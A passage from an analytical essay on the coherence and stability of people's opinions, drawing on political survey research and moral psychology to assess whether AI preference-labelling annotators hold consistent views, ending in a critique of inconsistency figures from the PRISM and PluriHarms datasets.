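| between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' opinions on foreign and domestic issues were slightly more closely associated than the public's opinions on different domestic issues. For some pairs of issues, the gap between candidates and the public was much larger. Views on the government's role in employment and in housing were associated at 0.59 among candidates and 0.08 among the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education also tended to favour engagement abroad (0.35), while members of the public who favoured such aid were slightly less likely to favour engagement abroad (−0.17).

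Race was an exception. Among members of the public, answers to a question about school desegregation and one about fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing had an association of 0.57. Among candidates, the association for a roughly similar pair of questions was only 0.31. Converse argued that this was because most people treated both questions as asking how they felt about a group they could easily picture, while candidates also had views about what the federal government should do.

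The same thing could happen in a test of autonomy. If all the users in the items were elderly, the answers might correlate well because annotators have consistent feelings about old people.

### Did people have opinions at all?

Weak associations between opinions across a population might only mean that each person combines opinions in their own way. Converse tested this possibility using repeated interviews with the same people. He reasoned that if their combinations were unusual but meaningful, they should give much the same answers the next time.

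In the survey Converse analyzed, the same people answered the same questions three times over four years. On a typical issue, only about 13 out of 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 out of 20 expected from guessing. Converse thought about 18 out of 20 members of Congress would do so, though he inferred this from their voting records rather than from repeated interviews.

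The timing of the changes was also revealing. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart. In fact, first-interview answers predicted third-interview answers about as well as second-interview answers did. Converse concluded that the public was a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who answered as if they were flipping a coin. If $p$ is the share with fixed opinions and the rest guess between two sides, then

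$$\text{agreement between two interviews} = p + \frac{1-p}{2}$$

An agreement of 65% gives a $p$ of 30%, so on a typical issue about 70% of respondents would have had no opinion.

The question that fitted this model best asked whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. The fit was almost perfect, and Converse put fewer than 20% of the electorate in the group with real opinions. Other issues fitted less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

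Under this model, even people who never change their answers may be guessing. A quarter of people who guess at random between two answers will give the same answer three times in a row. If 20% of people have fixed opinions and 80% guess, then half of those who give the same answer all three times are guessing.

### Or were the questions at fault?

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from vagueness in the questions and answer options, not from any failure by the respondents. He built a model that allowed for this vagueness, estimated how much there was, and applied the estimates to the main earlier study.

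A calculation shows why this dispute was hard to settle. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion, with equal numbers on each side, but the question wording is so unclear that each person answers against their own opinion 23% of the time. The table compares this case with Converse's mixture.

| | 30% have fixed opinions, 70% guess | Everyone has a fixed opinion and slips 23% of the time |
|---|---|---|
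| Same side in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Same side in all three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Two answers on each side in four interviews | 26% | 18% |

In this simplified case, both explanations predict the same share of people giving each sequence of answers across three interviews, so telling them apart would take a fourth. Similarly, if a third of annotators' choices change between two sittings, the tester can't tell whether some annotators have no opinion or all of them are somewhat unsure.

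Converse also found, though, that people who had brought up a particular issue, such as race, without being prompted gave much steadier answers to the standard question on it. Their answers were nearly as stable as people's party loyalties. If the questions had been too vague for anyone to answer reliably, these people should have struggled too. However, people who care about an issue may also be better at working out what a vague question means, so the result doesn't show that everyone else lacked an opinion.

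Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that a series of later researchers agreed with Achen that people's true attitudes are overwhelmingly stable. They also note that in surveys with three and five rounds of interviews, almost all the instability appears to be random rather than real changes of mind. They take a position between the two and treat survey answers as constructed preferences.

Researchers still disagree about whether survey answers change because respondents lack opinions or because the questions are faulty. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, a recent paper from Harvard, revisits this debate. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, a trade-press account, about 23% of answers change when people are asked the same question again. The figure was almost the same in a 1948 study in Elmira, New York, which asked people about their vote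 twice, a month apart.

*Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, the summary of a talk, concludes that people have stable preferences but report them with errors, and that most of the variability in their answers comes from an inherent human characteristic. This supports Achen's view that opinions are stable, but not the hope that better wording would make the answers stable.

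If everyone is equally prone to such errors and 23% of answers to a two-option question change, each person gives her true answer about 87% of the time. An annotator who changes a quarter of her choices on a retest could therefore have a real preference about every item.

### Averaging many answers

If single answers contain a lot of random error, averaging many of them should reduce it. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged answers to many questions within broad areas such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers and predicted people's presidential votes far better. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, also argue that researchers have overstated how unstable and incoherent the public is.

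These results are good evidence against the view that most people have no political opinions. They are weaker evidence that each person's opinions fit together, because averaging answers cancels out stable views on single issues along with the errors. Measuring how much those single-issue views affect answers requires asking each person about several issues more than once.

### Ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability

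Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan used data of this kind in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018). The political scientist David Broockman had surveyed 1,137 Americans in January 2014 and 513 of them again in late February. They answered 13 questions on prominent issues, including taxes, abortion and immigration.

Each question offered seven specific policies in order. The middle one was the current policy, the options on either side matched the typical Democratic and Republican positions, and the outer ones were more extreme. Specific options leave less room for people to interpret the scale differently.

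Lauderdale and colleagues split the variation in the answers into three parts, which they call ideology (positions), idiosyncrasy (item-specific views) and instability (noise). The variance model in the previous section makes a similar split.

| Source of variation | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 14% | 11–17% |
| Idiosyncrasy | 42% | 38–45% |
| Instability | 45% | 41–48% |

These are shares of the variation in answers, not people, so they don't mean that 14% of Americans are ideological. If ideology mattered equally on every issue, answers to two different questions would correlate at about 0.14, or 0.25 after correcting for noise. The corrected figure for items within a personality scale was 0.36.

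On this evidence, Converse was right that one dimension explains little of what the public thinks, but wrong to dismiss the idea that people hold real opinions in unusual combinations. He took unstable answers as proof against that idea, but unstable answers can still contain three times as much idiosyncrasy as ideology. The later survey was also more likely to find stable answers, because the gap between interviews was six weeks instead of two years and the options were much more specific.

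The shares varied widely between issues. Ideology mattered most for Medicare, taxes, Social Security and health care, which all concern the size of government. People had stable opinions on immigration and marijuana, but these could hardly be predicted from their other opinions. Opinions on unions were unstable and only weakly related to other opinions. The same people would therefore look more coherent in a test with four items like Medicare than in one with four items like immigration, where their views would be firm but unrelated.

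The shares also depended on who was answering. Lauderdale and colleagues divided respondents by how well they did on eight factual questions about politics.

| | Ideology | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| High political knowledge | 23% | 38% |
| Low political knowledge | 12% | 51% |

The two groups' opinions were also organised differently. Opinions on guns and unions were the best predictors of other opinions among people with low knowledge, but among the worst for people with high knowledge. A single scale fitted to everyone could therefore make one group look less coherent than it is. On questions that both state legislators and citizens had answered, ideology explained 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens.

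Some results depend on how the data are analyzed. Allowing a second dimension raised the share for ideology from 14% to 24%, so part of what looked like idiosyncrasy was a position on another scale. Merging the seven options into three (the current policy and a change in either direction) raised it from 14% to 20%, and the share for instability fell by the same amount. People's answers were more stable on which way policy should move than on how far. If annotators are similar, a choice between two replies will be more stable than a rating of how much better one of them is.

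Some evidence also suggests that idiosyncratic opinions affect behaviour. *Idiosyncratic issue opinion and political choice* (Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty, 2025) analyses repeated surveys of British voters and finds that such opinions are widespread and significantly shape political choices. That would be surprising if the opinions were only stable reactions to question wording.

### What a middling score can hide

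A reliable average, like a high Cronbach's alpha, doesn't show that any respondent holds coherent positions. If ideology mattered equally on every issue in the American survey, a single answer would correlate at about 0.55 with the same person's answer six weeks later, and an average of 20 answers would correlate at about 0.88 with the same average six weeks later. Yet three-quarters of the stable variation in each answer would be unrelated to the person's general position.

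Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that such scores show how often a person's preferred policies are liberal and how often they are conservative. He says researchers misinterpret a score in the middle of the scale as a preference for moderate policies.

Two people can both average 4 on four of the seven-option questions but want very different policies. One might choose option 4 every time because she likes current policy. The other might choose 1, 7, 1 and 7 because she wants drastic change, in a liberal direction on two issues and a conservative direction on the other two. A politician who supported current policy on every issue would please the first person on all of them and the second on none.

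Comparing scores can therefore give a false picture of how well politicians represent people. Most citizens have middling scores and most legislators don't, so legislators look more extreme. Broockman finds that legislators are about as moderate as citizens in the policies they favour on each issue. Legislators differ mainly in taking the same side more consistently across issues.

A developer could make the same mistake with Ruth, whose total score suggests a moderate view of autonomy. If the developer tried to satisfy her by giving everyone a moderate reply, such as partial help with a long warning, she might dislike all four replies.

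### Sorting people into types

Some people with middling scores really are moderates, and Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) tried to identify them in *Moderates*. A moderate's answers should follow a predictable pattern. She might oppose raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour, which counts as a conservative answer, and also oppose cutting it to $5, which counts as a liberal one. Both answers fit a single position in the middle.

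The researchers used American election surveys from 2012 to 2018 with more than 280,000 respondents, and a 2010 survey that asked 1,300 people 133 policy questions. They turned every answer into a choice between two sides. Their model compares three descriptions of each person. The person's answers may follow from a position on one liberal-conservative dimension, as in the item models described earlier. She may have genuine opinions that the dimension describes poorly. Or she may be answering as if at random, because she isn't paying attention or has no opinions.

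Classification works by asking how probable her exact pattern of answers would be under each description. In general form, the probability that she belongs to type $k$ is

$$P(k \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{w_k L_k}{\sum_m w_m L_m}$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the population that belongs to the type and $L_k$ is the probability that someone of that type would give those answers. For the one-dimensional type, $L_k$ is an average over all the positions she might hold.

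The invented example of the four risky requests can illustrate this if the three types are equally common and positions on autonomy have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. People of the random type are equally likely to say the assistant should help or decline. People of the third type share an unusual set of opinions, and each has an 80% chance of answering any item as Ruth does. Hana, a new annotator, thinks an assistant should stay out of decisions about food and medicine. She would have it help the tired student and the climber, but not the person fasting or the patient.

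| Probability of belonging to each type | Tom | Ruth | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| one position on autonomy | 80% | under 1% | 42% |
| shared unusual opinions | 6% | 87% | 1% |
| random answers | 14% | 13% | 56% |

The model classifies Tom and Ruth sensibly. Hana has a clear reason for her answers, but the model gives her almost no chance of belonging to the group with genuine opinions off the main dimension, because she doesn't hold the unusual opinions that group shares. It classifies her as probably guessing, with a fair chance of holding a position on autonomy. Four answers are also too few for a real classification, since Fowler and colleagues found in simulations that they needed at least 20 questions per person.

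In a summary of the results, Fowler (2022) reports that one dimension best describes the views of nearly three-quarters of Americans, most of whom are moderate. Fowler and colleagues estimate that about one in five have genuine views that the dimension describes poorly, and that fewer than one in ten seem to answer at random. The researchers found that these types predicted who would give extreme answers to questions left out of the model. In U.S. House elections, moderates' choices responded four to five times as strongly to the candidates' ideologies as those of liberals and conservatives did.

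The figures of 75% of people and 14% of the variation are compatible because they measure different things. Fowler and colleagues ask which of three descriptions fits a person best, and they explicitly allow people of the one-dimensional type to have idiosyncratic views on single issues. One dimension can therefore fit someone better than the alternatives and still explain only a small part of what she thinks, so the 75% figure doesn't mean that most people would pass a strict test of coherence.

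The figure may also be too high. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, object that the method assumes one dimension summarises a person's views well unless she answers randomly or belongs to a single cluster with distinctive views. People may instead depart from the main dimension in hundreds of different ways, as Ruth and Hana do. In simulations, Broockman and Lauderdale found that the method greatly overstates how many people the dimension describes. They conclude that it remains doubtful whether people who give mixed answers support centrist policies.

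The objection seems right, and it applies to any attempt to sort annotators into coherent and incoherent types. The result depends on which kinds of incoherence the model allows for. A tester should at least simulate annotators with many combinations of settled views and see how often her method calls them coherent.

### Does changing one opinion change the others?

Converse used "constraint" in two senses. The studies discussed so far concern the first, which is whether one opinion predicts another at a given time. The second is whether a change in one opinion leads a person to change others to match. Coppock and Green (2022) tested the second experimentally and, according to Fowler and colleagues, found that shifting people's position on one issue did not systematically shift their positions on ideologically related ones.

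This makes it unlikely that people routinely look for conflicts among their opinions and resolve them. But it doesn't rule out a shared position. An argument that wild swimming is safer than it looks might persuade an annotator to help the swimmer without changing how much she values autonomy, in which case she would have no reason to change her answer about the patient. To test for a shared position, the experimenter would need to present an argument about autonomy itself and check whether answers changed on items the argument never mentioned.

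### From policies to chatbot replies

Annotators may well be less coherent about chatbot replies than voters are about policy. Converse thought people mostly pick up constraint from others, as ready-made packages of opinions. Political parties show their supporters which opinions go together, but nobody has told annotators, for example, that someone who would help the climber should also help the patient.

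Most annotators have also thought less about when a chatbot should refuse a request than about taxes or abortion. Lauderdale and colleagues expected responses on less prominent issues to be less stable, with ideology and idiosyncrasy each explaining a smaller share of the variation. If this holds for labelling, much of the inconsistency will be noise or non-attitudes, and fewer annotators will resemble Ruth.

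However, the political surveys were a harder test of coherence. Their questions covered the whole of politics, whereas a tester writes items on autonomy to share one consideration. In Converse's data, the public's opinions were about twice as strongly associated within domestic or foreign policy as between the two. People should answer items on a single value more consistently than a mixture of questions on taxes, guns and immigration, provided the tester has defined the value well.

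Annotators also judge concrete outputs, such as the exact words the assistant would say to the patient. Converse's housing question, which produced the least stable answers of all, asked people to judge an abstract relationship between government and business. Concrete items should therefore be easier to answer the same way twice.

People's answers to different items may not fit together. Converse cites research in which Americans widely supported general principles of freedom and tolerance, but their support was much less clear in specific cases. He thought that people sincerely held both opinions and didn't see that the case fell under the principle. An annotator could likewise believe that adults should make their own choices, yet say every time she is asked that the assistant should turn a patient away.

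The political percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a labelling project will find, but a project could copy the survey design that produced them. With 13 questions and 513 people who answered twice, Lauderdale and colleagues estimated each share to within about four percentage points. A similar number of annotators could rate 13 replies on one value and rate them again six weeks later. The project should record which guidelines the annotators had read, since annotators can learn from guidelines which answers belong together, much as voters learn this from parties.

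## Do people judge moral cases from a single position?

Annotators spend more time judging what an assistant should do when somebody might get hurt than judging tax policy, so the closest research is in moral psychology, where people judge concrete cases of harm and help. This research suggests that some people who look inconsistent when their answers are measured on one scale are consistent when their answers are measured on two, and that people change their answers mostly when a case is a close call.

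### One theory, two values

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. It departs from ordinary morality by demanding large sacrifices for strangers and by allowing people to harm the innocent when that does more good overall. Philosophers derive both views from one principle. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, tested whether non-philosophers who accept one also tend to accept the other.

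Earlier researchers had mostly asked about sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and had counted pushing as the utilitarian answer. People with psychopathic traits gave that answer more often, which was puzzling because psychopaths care little about anyone else's welfare.

Kahane and colleagues drew up 94 statements and had 11 moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer, review them. Then 960 people rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with each statement on a revised list of 77. The first factor analysis was messy, with 19 factors by one common rule. The researchers dropped statements that weren't clearly related to any factor and ran the analysis again, ten times in all, until they had four factors. They kept the first two and dropped the others, because many people who aren't utilitarians also reject traditional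 moral rules (the third factor) or accept a well-meant lie (the fourth).

The result was the nine-item Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Five items measure impartial beneficence, for example by asking whether we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. Four measure instrumental harm, for example by asking whether it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282, so a person's score on one set barely predicts their score on the other.

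The researchers also compared how well different models fitted the data, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 was their minimum. A two-factor model scored 0.967 and a one-factor model scored 0.287. These scores exaggerate the difference, because the one-factor model was fitted to 15 items, including six about traditional morality, while the two-factor model covered only the final nine. The near-zero correlations are better evidence. The researchers had also dropped one item partly because it mixed harm with impartiality, so the two values may be easier to separate on the scale than in real cases.

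Suppose Maya rates all five beneficence items 6 and all four harm items 2. Her average is 4.2, almost the same as that of someone who answers 4 every time. Her answers look erratic on a single scale of utilitarianism, but they are perfectly consistent within each set of items. Many people show a similar split. In the second sample, 114 of the 282 participants were above the midpoint on one set but not on the other. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) still allows for an overall score alongside the two separate ones, but for these people the overall score hides the difference between the two sets.

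Adding enough scales can make anyone look coherent, because nine items on nine separate scales can't conflict. A second scale is therefore useful only if it predicts answers to new cases. Kahane and colleagues tested this with three dilemmas that set the greater good against self-interest or loyalty to one's country. Beneficence scores correlated with the answers at 0.50, and harm scores at 0.07. Beneficence scores also correlated with how much of an imagined $100 bonus people would give to charity (0.40), while harm scores barely did (0.03). The two scales were less distinct in dilemmas like the trolley problem. People who scored high on harm were more willing to accept the sacrifice (0.32), but so were people who scored high on beneficence (0.21), and the difference between the two correlations wasn't significant.

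Among 81 people who worked on or studied moral philosophy, the two sets of items correlated at 0.75. These participants may have learned from the theory which opinions belong together, as voters learn from parties. But the researchers deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it, and a wide spread of positions raises the correlation. The correlation was about as high among graduate students (0.74) as among more senior philosophers (0.78), so if people learn to connect the two values, they have done so by graduate school.

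The split may not appear in every population. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) used a Chinese version of the scale and reported an alpha of 0.89 for all nine items, 0.79 for beneficence and 0.86 for harm. If the items vary about equally, these figures imply that the two scores correlated at about 0.74, roughly as high as among the philosophers. These respondents may connect the two values. But all nine items are keyed in the same direction, so a habit of agreeing with statements would also raise the correlation.

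Respect for autonomy could divide similarly. Telling a user how dangerous a winter climb is respects her choice, and so does helping her plan it, but an annotator might consistently favour the first and oppose the second.

### Pairing cases to separate motives

Someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge to save five others may feel strongly about causing harm or may care little about saving the five, and counting refusals can't show which. Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, addressed this with process dissociation, a method from memory research. They compared dilemmas in which two principles conflict with matching ones in which the principles agree.

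*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes one of the pairs. In one version, a mother carrying a child falls in front of a car that can't stop in time, and the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. Minimising harm favours swerving, but a rule against harming people forbids it. In the other version, a group of children is standing where the old lady was, so both principles oppose swerving.

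The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability $U$. When it doesn't, an aversion to causing harm decides the answer with probability $D$. If neither does, she accepts the harm. Her chances of rejecting the harmful act are then

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{agree}) = U + (1-U)D, \qquad P(\text{reject} \mid \text{conflict}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U$, and the second then gives $D$:

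$$U = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{agree}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{conflict}), \qquad D = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{conflict})}{1-U}$$

Conway and Gawronski used ten dilemmas of each kind. Here are three invented participants.

| | Rejects when principles agree | Rejects when principles conflict | $U$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Beth | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
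| Carl | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The usual count includes only the conflicting cases, so all three people get the same result. Amir accepts harm only when it prevents something worse, while Carl accepts it just as often when it makes things worse. Carl's answers are what we would expect from someone guessing, but the equations still assign him a moderate aversion to harm. Researchers using this method therefore also need to retest people to detect non-attitudes.

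A tester could use the same design to separate respect for the law from a wish to protect users by writing each risky request in two versions, one legal and one illegal. Vera, who cares only about the law, would decline every illegal request and no legal one. She would score 1 for respecting the law, but her score for protecting users would be undefined (0 divided by 0), because the law determines all her answers and none are left to show whether she also wants to protect users.

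Conway and Gawronski found that distracting people with a mental task lowered $U$ but not $D$, and that encouraging empathy raised $D$ but not $U$. Ludwig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the two scores correlated at only 0.10. These results suggest that $U$ and $D$ reflect two largely separate motives.

A serious objection is that the scores are too imprecise to describe one person. If each answer is treated as an independent draw, Beth's $U$ of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.20, so her true score could plausibly be anything from zero to 0.7. Errors in $U$ also carry over into $D$. If Beth had rejected one more harm in the conflicting cases, her $U$ would have been 0.20 and her $D$ 0.75. If she had rejected one more in the other cases, her $U$ would have been 0.40 and her $D$ 0.83. Chance errors can therefore move the two scores in opposite directions or in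 the same direction, so a weak correlation between them is poor evidence that the motives are separate.

The scores also depend on which motive the model applies first. If it applies aversion to harm first, and concern for outcomes only when aversion to harm doesn't decide the answer, Beth's $D$ falls to 0.50 and her $U$ rises to 0.60. Both versions reproduce her answers exactly, so her answers can't show which is right.

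The best reply is that the method works better for comparing groups. Random errors largely cancel out in an average, and they wouldn't explain why distraction and empathy affected different scores. Ludwig and colleagues accept that $D$ may reflect explicit moral principles as well as emotion, but still regard the two scores as measures of distinct tendencies. In their experiments, people had higher $D$ and lower $U$ when the harm was a means to the goal than when it was a side effect, a pattern that the usual count couldn't reveal. Researchers still use the method. *The impact of adolescent clinical depression and depressive symptoms on moral thinking* (2025) uses ten dilemmas of each kind, but twenty dilemmas aren't enough to judge one annotator.

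In process dissociation, a reluctance to act can also look like a moral principle. Someone who never wants to intervene would reject all twenty harms and get the highest possible $D$. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, by Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, therefore introduced a model with a separate score for preferring inaction. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2021), a critique of the model, explains that the design uses four kinds of dilemma, one for each combination of whether moral norms favour acting and whether the consequences do. Someone who refuses to act in all four is following neither the norms nor the consequences.

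An annotator who always picks the refusal poses the same problem. To detect her, the tester needs requests that would be wrong to refuse, such as a user asking how to help someone who has stopped breathing.

### The same choice on ten days

Researchers who want algorithms to reflect people's moral views usually question each person only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their dependants and their time on the waiting list.

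Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people were less likely to recognise them. The researchers measured stability as the share of occasions on which a person chose their more frequent pick, so the minimum is 50%. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, stability was 99% or higher for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% for three pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

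Given how much people varied, a stability of 86% still means that two answers from the same person to one of the divisive pairs would differ about one time in five. That is close to the 23% that researchers have found for survey questions. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 8% to 20% of people switched sides on sacrificial dilemmas. The kidney figures may overstate stability, because 30 of the 82 people recruited gave too few answers to count, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious.

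Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the divisive pairs people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On one pair, for example, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Complexity doesn't seem to explain the changes either, because the patients differed on five features in all three divisive pairs but also in one of the very stable pairs.

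Close calls explain more of the instability in people's choices. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the two patients. On the divisive pairs, a person's choices tended to be more stable the further apart her two scores were (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the repeated pairs supplied a fifth of the choices used to estimate the weights. If someone always chose the same patient in a repeated pair, those choices would shift her estimated weights in that patient's favour and widen the gap between the scores. Estimating the weights from the other pairs alone would avoid this problem.

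If the finding holds, much of the instability is compatible with a single position. Someone with fixed weights should waver when two patients score almost equally, just as an annotator should waver over an item at her own position. But close calls are also the most informative questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concerns methods that choose each new question based on a person's earlier answers, and concludes that their usefulness depends partly on how much her answers are likely to vary. A tester who concentrates on close calls should therefore ask each one more than once.

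Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's overall approach changed between sessions. They trained a separate model on each session and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people.

The comparison is uneven, however, because each single-session model learned from about 60 choices, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions, up to 600 choices. With less data, the single-session models contain more error and so agree less. As a control, the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, and even these people's sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

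The gap between real and simulated people is therefore nine points, which the researchers take as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. A gap could also appear if real people only wavered on close calls, because the simulated people never wavered. A fairer control would give each simulated person fixed weights and some randomness when two patients score nearly the same.

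### When a trait doesn't apply

All the explanations so far for inconsistent answers depend on everyone having a position on the value, or on two narrower values. Personality psychologists have considered whether a trait might describe only some people. They were trying to explain why people's behaviour in one situation predicted their behaviour in another so poorly, with correlations rarely above 0.30.

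In 1974, Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested that such figures combine two kinds of people. If behaviour correlated at 0.60 across situations for half of a group and at zero for the other half, the overall correlation could be 0.30, which would describe neither half. In 1988, Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice introduced the word "metatrait" for the trait of having, or not having, a particular trait. Similarly, Ruth may have no position on autonomy, even if she has a consistent one on honesty or privacy. Her answers would then not be incoherent, because the scale would not apply to her.

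The idea is plausible but has proved difficult to measure. Bem and Allen did so partly by asking people how consistent they were. Greaner and Penner (1982), in *The reliability and validity of Bem and Allen's measure of cross-situational consistency*, asked people such questions twice and found that the answers had quite low retest reliability. An annotator's report that she is consistent about autonomy would therefore be weak evidence that she is.

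Reise and Waller (1993), in *Traitedness and the Assessment of Response Pattern Scalability*, tried to infer traitedness from people's answers instead. They calculated a person-fit statistic for 1,000 people on each of 11 personality scales. Its split-half reliability was low: how well someone's answers fitted the expected pattern on half of a scale's items only weakly predicted how well they fitted on the other half. Reise and Waller still thought such statistics, used with care, could reveal something about how a trait is organised in an individual.

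Low reliability doesn't show that everyone is equally consistent, because short tests measure consistency badly. Suppose that for 95% of annotators, the spread of their answers around their own position is between 0.6 and 1.6 times the typical spread. If each annotator's spread were measured on four items and again on four others, the two measurements (on a log scale) would correlate at only about 0.21. A correlation of 0.80 would require about 34 items in each set.

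## What has been found in preference-labelling data?

There seems to be no published study in which annotators of AI outputs answered a set of items written to measure one value. The closest is Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They found that individual annotators sometimes gave very different ratings to the same or similar material, and that those whose ratings varied more within a topic tended to be more lenient about harm. However, several of their figures seem larger than the data support, and variation within a topic is a poor measure of coherence.

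### What the annotators rated

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people scored chatbots' replies. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, the participants came from 75 countries and the replies from 21 language models. Participants first wrote a few sentences about their own values and how an AI should behave. In each conversation, they scored the opening replies on a scale up to 100. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two replies at every later turn for the participant to score.

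The participants conducted their own conversations, so different people mostly judged different items, and nobody selected the items to share a value.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 prompts in random order. Annotators imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer to the prompt, then rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle defined the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking defined the top. The median participant took 65 minutes, and the researchers excluded eight others who failed attention checks.

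To get prompts of varying severity, Li and colleagues started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels, where people were likely to disagree. Annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the intended levels.

### The same reply, scored twice

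Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM data for cases where one annotator had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them by hand into their four kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Cases |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 |
| Constructed preference | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 |
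| Genuine but uncrystallized preference | 1 |

The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the four cases about contested values. They see this as support for their categories, but it follows largely from how they sorted the cases. They did so partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they could think of none for a greeting. They acknowledge that they can't say how common non-attitudes are in general, because they examined only inconsistent cases.

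Some of the 44 cases may not be retests. In one, the user thanks the chatbot for its advice, the reply mentions tips on investing, and the annotator gave that reply scores of 100 and 50. The exchange must have come after the opening turn, when a single model wrote both replies and could easily have produced the same short text twice. The annotator may have seen two identical replies together and felt obliged to prefer one. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but the filters they list don't require different turns. If some pairs did appear together, their scores provide little evidence about whether a person's judgement is stable over time.

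### An inconsistency rate that barely changes

The 44 cases came from a wider search for similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. In 136 of those pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. They repeated the count on a far larger pool of pairs, using different similarity thresholds, to check that the result didn't depend on their definition of "similar".

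| Minimum similarity of the prompts | Pairs in PRISM | Scores at least 15 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60,557 | 54.0% |
| 0.80 | 46,026 | 54.8% |
| 0.90 | 43,933 | 54.9% |
| 1.00 | 26,582 | 54.8% |

They present the steady rate as a sign of robustness, but it is odd. If annotators were reacting inconsistently to similar prompts, the gaps should shrink as the prompts become more alike, yet the rate stayed the same even when the prompts were identical.

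A likely explanation is that the replies were different. An annotator who gives a good reply 80 and a poor one 40 has done the task as intended. PRISM contains 68,371 scored replies to 27,172 messages, or about 2.5 per message. If each turn after the first produced exactly two replies, the dataset has at least 61,000 pairs of replies to the same message, more than twice the number of identical-prompt pairs in the check.

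The same problem may affect another prominent figure, Ghafouri and colleagues' report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This is close to the rate in the larger pool and far above the 20% in the smaller one, so it probably comes from the larger pool. If so, it mostly measures how often people give different scores to different replies.

### Seven pairs of prompts about harm

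PluriHarms annotators rated prompts without seeing any replies, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators' ratings on seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 comparisons. In 240 of them (36%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart, and the researchers counted all 240 as inconsistent.

The researchers had judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful in four of the seven pairs. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the annotator had rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, so nearly half of these comparisons were sensible answers. The paper's main text and appendix define the categories differently, but only the appendix's definitions fit the published counts.

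A stricter count in the same paper avoids this problem. It includes gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and reversals of more than 15 points between unequal ones. By this count, 78 comparisons (11.6%) were inconsistent, with 47 large gaps and 31 reversals.

The large gaps occurred mainly in two of the three equivalent pairs.

| Pair | Average rating of each prompt | Annotators with a gap over 30 points |
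|---|---|---|
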